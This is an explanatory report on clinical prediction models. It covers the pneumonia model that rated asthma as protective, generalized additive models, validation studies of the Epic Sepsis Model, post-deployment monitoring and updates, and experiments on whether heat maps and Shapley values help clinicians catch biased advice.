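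Parts of this account come only from Caruana. The 1997 paper does not print the asthma rule, and neither does an earlier paper on the rule program, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues' *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). The team never showed that the neural network had learned the pattern. They reasonably inferred that it had, because it was trained on the same data as the rule program. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues confirmed the pattern in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), which reanalysed the same records and found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%.

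Rejecting the network sacrificed little accuracy, since its AUC on these patients was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's 0.84. In a 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and found that all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Researchers would have needed about 450,000 patients, on average, to show that any of the other models differed from logistic regression.

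Caruana and colleagues also mention a much wider gap, 0.86 for a neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. It comes from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. On that dataset, the rule program scored 0.85, not significantly below the network. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when the researchers trained it on fewer patients, and they suspected that their method of choosing variables had made the final version worse. So the wide gap is due more to one poor model than to any accuracy lost by using a model people can read.

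### How good treatment makes a dangerous illness look safe

The asthma error is a case of confounding by treatment. Doctors treat some high-risk patients more aggressively, and because the treatment works, the records understate the danger those patients were in. A model trained on the records predicts what happens to such patients under the usual care, not what would happen without it.

In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. It sends those with asthma to intensive care and the rest to an ordinary ward. A model learns the death rates, and the hospital then starts sending home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

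| | Patients | Care before the model | Deaths before | Predicted risk | Care after the model | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | Intensive care | 60 | 6% | Home | 250 |
| No asthma | 9,000 | Ward | 900 | 10% | Ward | 900 |

The model's predictions are perfectly accurate for the care patients used to receive. Once the hospital acts on those predictions, 190 more people die, because a quarter of asthma patients die without intensive care.

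Testing the model on old records would not reveal the problem. A model that ranks patients by asthma alone, with asthma patients as the lowest risk, has an AUC of 0.52 on those records. A corrected model that ranks them as the highest risk scores 0.48, which is worse than guessing. The dangerous model would also score higher in external validation if the other hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care too.

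Retraining the model wouldn't fix the problem for long either. The new records would show a 25% death rate among asthma patients, so the updated model would rate them as high risk and doctors would resume sending asthma patients to intensive care. Their death rate would fall, and the next update could rate them as low risk again, leading doctors to send them home.

### Reading and editing a generalized additive model

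Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, or GAM. A GAM works out a separate contribution from each variable and adds the contributions together:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the predicted outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and each function f turns the value of one variable into a number of points. When the outcome is death, which has probability p, the function g is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. A GAM can learn curves instead, so the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb.

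The final model also included terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ) for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables. These terms are necessary when the effect of one variable depends on another. Cancer, for instance, raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

Anyone can check a GAM by looking at its graphs. Each variable has a graph showing how many points each of its values adds or subtracts, and each pair has a heat map. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 subtracts about 0.25 points, being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one. The baseline is about −2.20, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. An 86-year-old with that fever, and with every other term at zero, would score −2.20 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of 30%. If asthma lowers the odds by 20%, it subtracts 0.22 points, and the same patient with asthma would have a predicted risk of 26%.

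A doctor looking through the graphs would see that asthma lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it. She could then delete the asthma term or redraw its graph to correct this. The researchers centre every term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because a related variable such as wheezing might pick up the same pattern.

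In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the database had recorded all heart rates between 40 and 120 as zero, a value that meant normal or not measured.

The model's graphs show exactly how it calculates a patient's risk, but not what causes the deaths. For example, the predicted risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the earlier jump might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, but they could not rule out chance or the influence of other variables.

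### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

On the pneumonia data, the GAMs were at least as accurate as the two opaque methods that Caruana and colleagues tested alongside them, random forests and boosted trees, both of which combine many small decision trees. The researchers repeated the comparison on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. These are the AUCs:

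| Model | Interpretable | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM for the larger task was harder to read because the task had 3,956 variables and the model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing a doctor the terms that matter most for her patient. This is useful, but nobody is likely to check all 4,000, so a bad term could go unnoticed until it affected someone.

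Evidence from other fields also suggests that the loss of accuracy is usually small for data in tables. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model performed consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more data and more variables, though their advantage narrowed over time. Only 12 of the papers were about health. Most of the networks were small by current standards, and 70% of those with a reported depth had a single hidden layer.

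Neural networks may be the wrong opaque models to compare with interpretable ones anyway. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, and that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables acting together. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three opaque models, including boosted trees, with three interpretable ones on seven non-clinical datasets, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The best interpretable model beat the best opaque one or came within 0.02 of it on six datasets, and was 0.06 behind on the seventh. The choice of interpretable model made a much larger difference. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.22 and another interpretable model scored 0.63.

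A hospital therefore can't assume that an interpretable model will perform as well as an opaque one, but it can easily test this by training both on the same table of data.

The comparison is harder for images and text because a GAM needs variables that mean the same thing for every patient. Age does, but the 5,000th pixel of a chest X-ray may show a rib in one patient and a lung in another, so a graph of its effect would be useless, as would a graph for the 50th word of a doctor's note. The pneumonia models avoided this problem because people had already read the X-rays and recorded findings such as a collapsed lung. If an opaque image model supplied those findings instead, doctors could see how the GAM used them but not how the image model produced them. The GAM results therefore don't settle the dispute between Rudin and her critics over images, and they are even weaker evidence about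 chatbots.

### Right for the wrong reasons in intensive care

Confounding by treatment also appears in records from after the 1980s. Lengerich and colleagues trained GAMs on three versions of one Boston hospital's intensive care database, the latest covering 76,540 hospital stays. The models linked very high blood sodium to a lower risk of death than moderately high sodium. Patients above 155 units were less likely to die than those at 145, the top of the healthy range. In the latest version, treatment with water and electrolytes became more common at the sodium levels where the risk fell.

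Creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the latest data, the risk was highest at moderately raised levels and lower at severe ones, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often. This effect was stronger than in the previous version of the data. Better treatment can make the records more misleading for a model used to decide who needs treatment.

Lengerich and colleagues argue that any accurate model trained on these records will have learned the sodium pattern, so a hospital that used one to set priorities could divert care from the patients who benefit most. They did not study a system in use or report any harm. Their explanation is plausible because they matched the dips in risk to recorded treatments, but they accept that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause.

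A related problem is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that works in the training data but has no dependable link to the disease. The X-ray model that picked up the word "portable" is an example. The pneumonia GAM may have learned a shortcut too. It assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for urea, a waste product measured in blood tests, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well. If so, the model relied indirectly on the doctors' judgement, and it would lose that clue if a hospital began testing everyone.

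### Whether other checks would have caught the error

In a conference talk, Caruana (2017) concluded from the case that a model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it, even with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95.

The case supports the weaker conclusion that reading a model exposes an error only if the reader recognises it. Everyone on the team knew that asthma was dangerous, but they did not notice the similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, even though they had readable models to study. One reason may be that there was so much to read, since the rule program's models contained 204 rules on average. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) notes more generally that a perfectly readable model can still rely on spurious patterns. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a newer kind of readable model, warns users not to treat the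 model's rules as causal or diagnostic without checking them against medical knowledge.

A surprising pattern may also be real. Perhaps chest pain brings people to hospital sooner, while their pneumonia is still mild. If so, new patients with chest pain would also arrive early, and a doctor who "corrected" the model's chest pain term would make its predictions worse. The doctor needs to know why the pattern exists before changing the term.

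Software can help with unfamiliar patterns. Lengerich and colleagues wrote statistical tests that search a GAM's curves for sudden jumps and for risks that rise and then fall, whether or not a doctor finds them odd. But asthma is a yes-or-no variable with no curve, so these tests would not have flagged it.

The team could also have tested the neural network without working out how it made its predictions. They could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. Doing the same for all 46 variables would have been easy, but it would not have covered every combination, since there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 sets of three. A GAM with pairs cannot contain an effect that depends on three variables together, because its formula only has terms for single variables and pairs. That guarantee is the best reason to prefer it when the accuracy is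 the same.

Causal analysis requires no access to the model. The first step is to ask whether a prediction would still hold if the treatment changed. Ambrosino and colleagues and the 1997 paper both acknowledged that their data covered only hospital patients, and that using the models to send people home meant assuming that anyone at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. A lung specialist could have said at once that this assumption was false for asthma. For a less familiar illness, the team could have checked which patients went to intensive care, if it had the records.

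Data on patients treated at home help only partly. The second dataset included some, and its neural network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Five of those 394 died or had another serious outcome, the same number as among the 280 patients whom doctors actually treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues (2005) had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

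A trial can test that assumption directly. Sending severely ill patients home at random would be unethical, so the 1997 paper proposed randomising which doctors saw the model's predictions. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors another pneumonia model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

Even a trial can miss an error that affects a small group. Suppose the hospital in the invented example runs a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, including 100 with asthma, and doctors in the model arm always follow the model. There would be about 115 deaths with the model and 96 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the asthma patients, there would be 25 deaths with the model and 6 without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers would find the error only if they counted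 those patients separately, and by then about 19 people would have died because of it.

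## The Epic Sepsis Model: an undisclosed formula in hundreds of hospitals

The pneumonia researchers chose logistic regression because a person could read and correct it. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, used the same kind of model to predict sepsis but did not publish the formula, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Secrecy, rather than complexity, made the model opaque. The case therefore helps to distinguish the benefits of disclosing a formula from those of testing it.

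### How a score becomes an alert

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to a US government figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors need to treat it quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths. But Karandeep Singh, a physician who helped lead the Michigan research on the model, says doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing. An alert is useful if it arrives before they recognise sepsis themselves.

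Epic's model takes its inputs from the patient's electronic record. The current version uses data including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. Every 15 minutes it calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score passes it, an alert prompts staff to consider treatment. Many hospitals let staff mute the alerts for a while.

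### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (7%). The researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

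They also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 6,971 stays and failed to flag 1,709 of the stays with sepsis. Subtraction gives the other numbers:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity = 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33%

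Positive predictive value = 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12%

The model missed two-thirds of the cases, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It still did better than flagging the same number of stays at random, which would have caught 18% of the cases, with 7% of alerts correct.

An alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient, so the researchers also looked at who had received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed did get antibiotics in time, so about 684 did not. In total, doctors were late with about 867 patients, and the model flagged 183 of them, or 21%. Staff would have had to respond to 38 flagged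 stays for each of those 183 patients.

Epic objected to the threshold. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which the company said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward would use a higher one to reduce false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients.

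With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer than a third of the cases. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC, so it cannot explain why the AUC was low. Epic's point about the 183 patients is better, since some of them might have benefited from earlier treatment. The study could not establish how many, because doctors may ignore an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight.

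### What counts as sepsis, and when it starts

Singh, unlike Epic, attributed the gap between the two sets of results mainly to the definition of sepsis. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices differ between hospitals and even departments. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the US government's health agencies, which include signs of organ damage.

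The two also disagreed about when sepsis begins. Epic dated it from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said "we know that clinicians miss sepsis", and a model trained on their actions learns to predict the cases they recognise.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The model's score jumps at a quarter past, and at four o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model would be credited with nearly two hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected an infection when the score rose.

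Kamran and colleagues tested how much the first version depended on such cases by counting only scores from before treatment. Dutta and colleagues report that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in this test, slightly worse than guessing.

How badly the first version performed depended on the hospital. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. If so, a good result at a community hospital would be little evidence that the model works at a cancer centre.

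### Why the failure stayed hidden

Epic released the first version in 2018, and the Michigan results appeared in 2021. In between, Epic gave hospitals performance figures, but HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports the Michigan team's complaint that vendors' performance documents are confidential and not peer-reviewed. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Even if they did, outside researchers could not check the documents or compare them with results from other hospitals.

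Epic's documents did include warnings about false alarms. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) describes an Epic report that gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a low threshold, not far from the 12% in Michigan. The more serious problems were that the model missed many cases and that some of its correct alerts came late. A hospital could discover these problems only by comparing the scores with its own patients' records.

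Nobody had a clear duty to make that comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues say hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as an example of an "accountability vacuum", in which laws exist but nobody has clearly assigned the work of testing, monitoring and correcting an AI system. Epic could say that each hospital had to tune the model, and a hospital could say that it had bought a finished product. Whether either would be liable for a missed case is a separate legal question.

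Ward staff saw the model's false alarms but could not easily notice the cases it missed, because those produced no alert. Most of the missed patients got antibiotics in time anyway because doctors were vigilant, which hid many of the model's errors. An alert that came after a doctor had begun to suspect sepsis would have looked like a success.

The Michigan team exposed the problem without the formula, by comparing scores with outcomes. This supports London and others who rank testing above explanation. A published formula might still have raised doubts sooner, because a doctor who saw that antibiotics raised the score could have asked how early the warning would come. But she could not have learned from the formula alone that the model would miss two-thirds of cases, because the miss rate depends on the patients.

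Testers also have to decide what to test for. The Michigan team and Epic both measured accuracy, but they got different results because they defined sepsis differently. The most useful test is whether patients do better, and researchers rarely run it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for studies of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Only three devices had studies that measured patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

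Dutta and colleagues found one study of the first Epic model that suggested a benefit. In it, Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to notice and record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

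### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret. It also defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ damage, instead of by billing codes, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients.

The second version is more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan's. They set each hospital's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The second version had a higher AUC and fewer false alarms at every site. Its AUC fell only slightly when they counted just the scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, which are common first steps when doctors suspect sepsis.

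Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Clinicians did not see the scores and so could not react to them, which makes this test cleaner. The AUC was 0.89. It did not fall when the researchers excluded scores produced after an order for cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they excluded scores produced after the first lactate test. Some of the model's apparent predictive ability may therefore still come from doctors already suspecting sepsis.

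The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, 5,832 involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one for hospital quality reporting. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 and about 6% or 7% under the other two.

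*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of measuring accuracy overstates it. Most studies give each hospital stay one result, based on its highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, the paper's version of this method used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, so earlier false alarms did not count. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because half of them left within five hours, whereas half of those with sepsis stayed for nearly a week or longer.

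Measured this way, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 at three hospitals near Boston, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell further, to 0.53, when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

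| Test | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | 2, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2, tuned | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Boston area, by stay | 2, untuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Boston area, by hour | 2, untuned | 0.62 | not given | 4% |

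The hourly result is probably too pessimistic for a tuned model. At Mass General Brigham, the tuned version had an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of each score. The two methods also differ, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy for each hour after admission, then averaged the results. Still, nurses respond to individual alerts, so the hourly count is closer to their experience than the count by stay.

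The improvement doesn't prove that complex models are better than readable ones, because Epic changed the definition of sepsis at the same time. Tuning can't fully explain the improvement, since the untuned version also did well when measured by hospital stay. None of these studies tested a readable model trained on the same data with the same definition, which is the comparison Rudin wants developers to report.

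The old results are out of date only for hospitals that have switched to the second version. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

The second version is also unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A hospital that reads only the AUC of 0.82 would not know that they were left out. None of the three studies of the second version measured whether it saves lives.

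### Monitoring a model after launch

A model that does well in a local test can later get worse. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, lists changes in laboratory equipment, patients, treatment and record-keeping as causes. It says that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that hospitals rarely have funding for it.

Surveys suggest that US hospitals monitor AI tools unevenly. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not continuously check for declining performance.

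Yesil (2026) makes a stronger claim in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, concluding that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". He bases this on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. His conclusion goes too far, because a study may not report oversight that a hospital has, and 12 studies are a small sample. Yesil also doesn't name the review, which makes its methods hard to check. The finding is better evidence that researchers neglect the subject than that hospitals have no oversight.

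Monitoring a sepsis model is difficult even for a hospital that wants to do it, because when doctors respond to an alert and prevent sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm. In a hypothetical example, a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent ten of those cases. The hospital's records now show ten cases among 100 alerts, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 10% when it was really 20%.

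Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with organ damage from another cause, the alert may count as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant rise in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely. But the hospitals were already using the first version's alerts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

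Silent testing avoids both problems before launch. After launch, a hospital could withhold alerts from a random group of patients, but it may be reluctant once staff depend on them. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

Hospitals can still track measures that don't depend on knowing who would have become ill. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a September 2026 review, recommends monitoring how often a system raises alerts, how often staff override them, and how results differ between patient groups. A sudden jump in alerts on one ward is a reason to investigate, even if nobody yet knows whether the alerts are correct.

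### Updates that change a system without its users knowing

Developers can correct a declining model by updating it, but users who have learned from experience when to trust the old version may not adjust to the new one. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) analyses cases in which a system gives a different output for the same input after an update and its users can't tell why.

The meaning of a score from Epic's model changed between versions and varied between health systems. In Michigan, the first version triggered an alert at a score of 6. For the second version, Epic suggested starting with a threshold of 25, and the score at which that version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems. A nurse who had learned to worry about a score of 10 would have to relearn which scores were worrying. Hospitals knew about this change because they chose to switch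 versions, but retraining or a change in how the software processes laboratory data can be much harder to notice.

An update can also harm some patients while improving the model's average performance. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis, 200 of whom also have cancer. The old version catches 600 patients, including 100 with cancer. The new version catches 650, but only 60 with cancer. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 65% overall but falls from 50% to 30% for patients with cancer. Staff on the cancer ward may still treat a low score as reassuring.

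Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users might not find out about a change to the model because the developer may keep no usable record of it, or may keep one that clinicians can't reach in time or that is too technical for them to use. Explaining the new version's outputs would not solve this, because a nurse on the cancer ward needs to know what has changed since last month.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting thresholds in advance, so that a developer or hospital must tell users about a change when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. If every update were announced, clinicians would soon ignore the messages, and stopping updates would leave hospitals with models that no longer suit their patients. In the invented example, a rule based only on overall sensitivity would trigger news of an improvement, and the cancer ward would get a warning only if the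 rule covered each group of patients. The proposal therefore depends on someone choosing the right groups beforehand, and Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested it in a hospital.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", such as an unplanned change that affects whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that many changes too small to require a new assessment still alter how clinicians should read the output. In the United States, the FDA lets developers specify in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will test them.

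Because of local tuning, two hospitals can use the same version of Epic's model and get different scores for identical patients. A doctor who moves between them may not know that the same score now means something different. An investigator who later examines a missed case needs to know the software version, the date of the last tuning, and the threshold in force at the time of the case.

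## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers had thousands of records and plenty of time to find the faults in the pneumonia and sepsis models, whereas a clinician has one patient's record and a few minutes. The safety argument for explanations depends on clinicians being more likely to catch a harmful recommendation when they can see the reasons for it. Several teams have tested this by giving clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes without.

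### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which they believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

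| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictitious, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to suggestions they believe come from a machine. It can't show how often a real product misleads them.

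*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them much less accurate than they were alone. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Explanations might therefore help by making answers easier to check.

### How heat maps and Shapley values work

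To make a heat map of an X-ray, software commonly calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

heat of pixel i = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

Here f is the model's score for a disease such as pneumonia, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The software gives the pixels with the largest values the hottest colours and lays these over the X-ray. Because the formula drops the plus or minus sign, the map doesn't show whether a hot area raised or lowered the score.

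A heat map can look sensible even when the model is useless, because it can trace the outlines in an image, which are there whatever the model has learned. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

Shapley values are the usual equivalent for a table of inputs such as age and temperature. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. For a medical model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and a baseline prediction:

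φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the share that goes to input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum covers every possible group. v(S) is the model's prediction when it has this patient's values only for the inputs in S and typical values for the rest. In effect, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the prediction moves when input i arrives.

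Suppose an invented model predicts a 10% risk of pneumonia for a patient with normal temperature and oxygen, 20% for one with only a fever, 30% for one with only low oxygen, and 60% for one with both. For a patient with both, there are two possible orders, and each counts for half:

Fever = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20 points

Low oxygen = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30 points

The shares add up to 50 points, which is exactly the gap between 10% and 60%. But a very different model can produce the same explanation:

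| | Neither | Fever only | Low oxygen only | Both | Fever's share | Low oxygen's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| Model B | 10% | 5% | 15% | 60% | 20 | 30 |

In model B, a fever on its own makes a patient look safer, an error much like the one about asthma. Yet for a patient with both fever and low oxygen, the Shapley values show fever raising the risk by 20 points. A doctor would find that reasonable and have no hint that the model might send home feverish patients whose oxygen is normal.

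The shares can mislead her about model A too. If the fever turned out to be a faulty thermometer reading, she might subtract 20 points and expect a risk of 40%, but the model would predict 30%.

The values are harder to compute for models with more variables. The 46 variables in the pneumonia study form about 70 trillion possible groups, so software generally has to estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

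### Heat maps and deliberately biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each case included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinician judged separately how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were to have caused it.

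Clinicians in the survey first assessed two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy, and then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate standard model, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heat maps with the predictions and 231 to receive the predictions alone. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

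*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it, even though the heat map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs.

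The changes below are in percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
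| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

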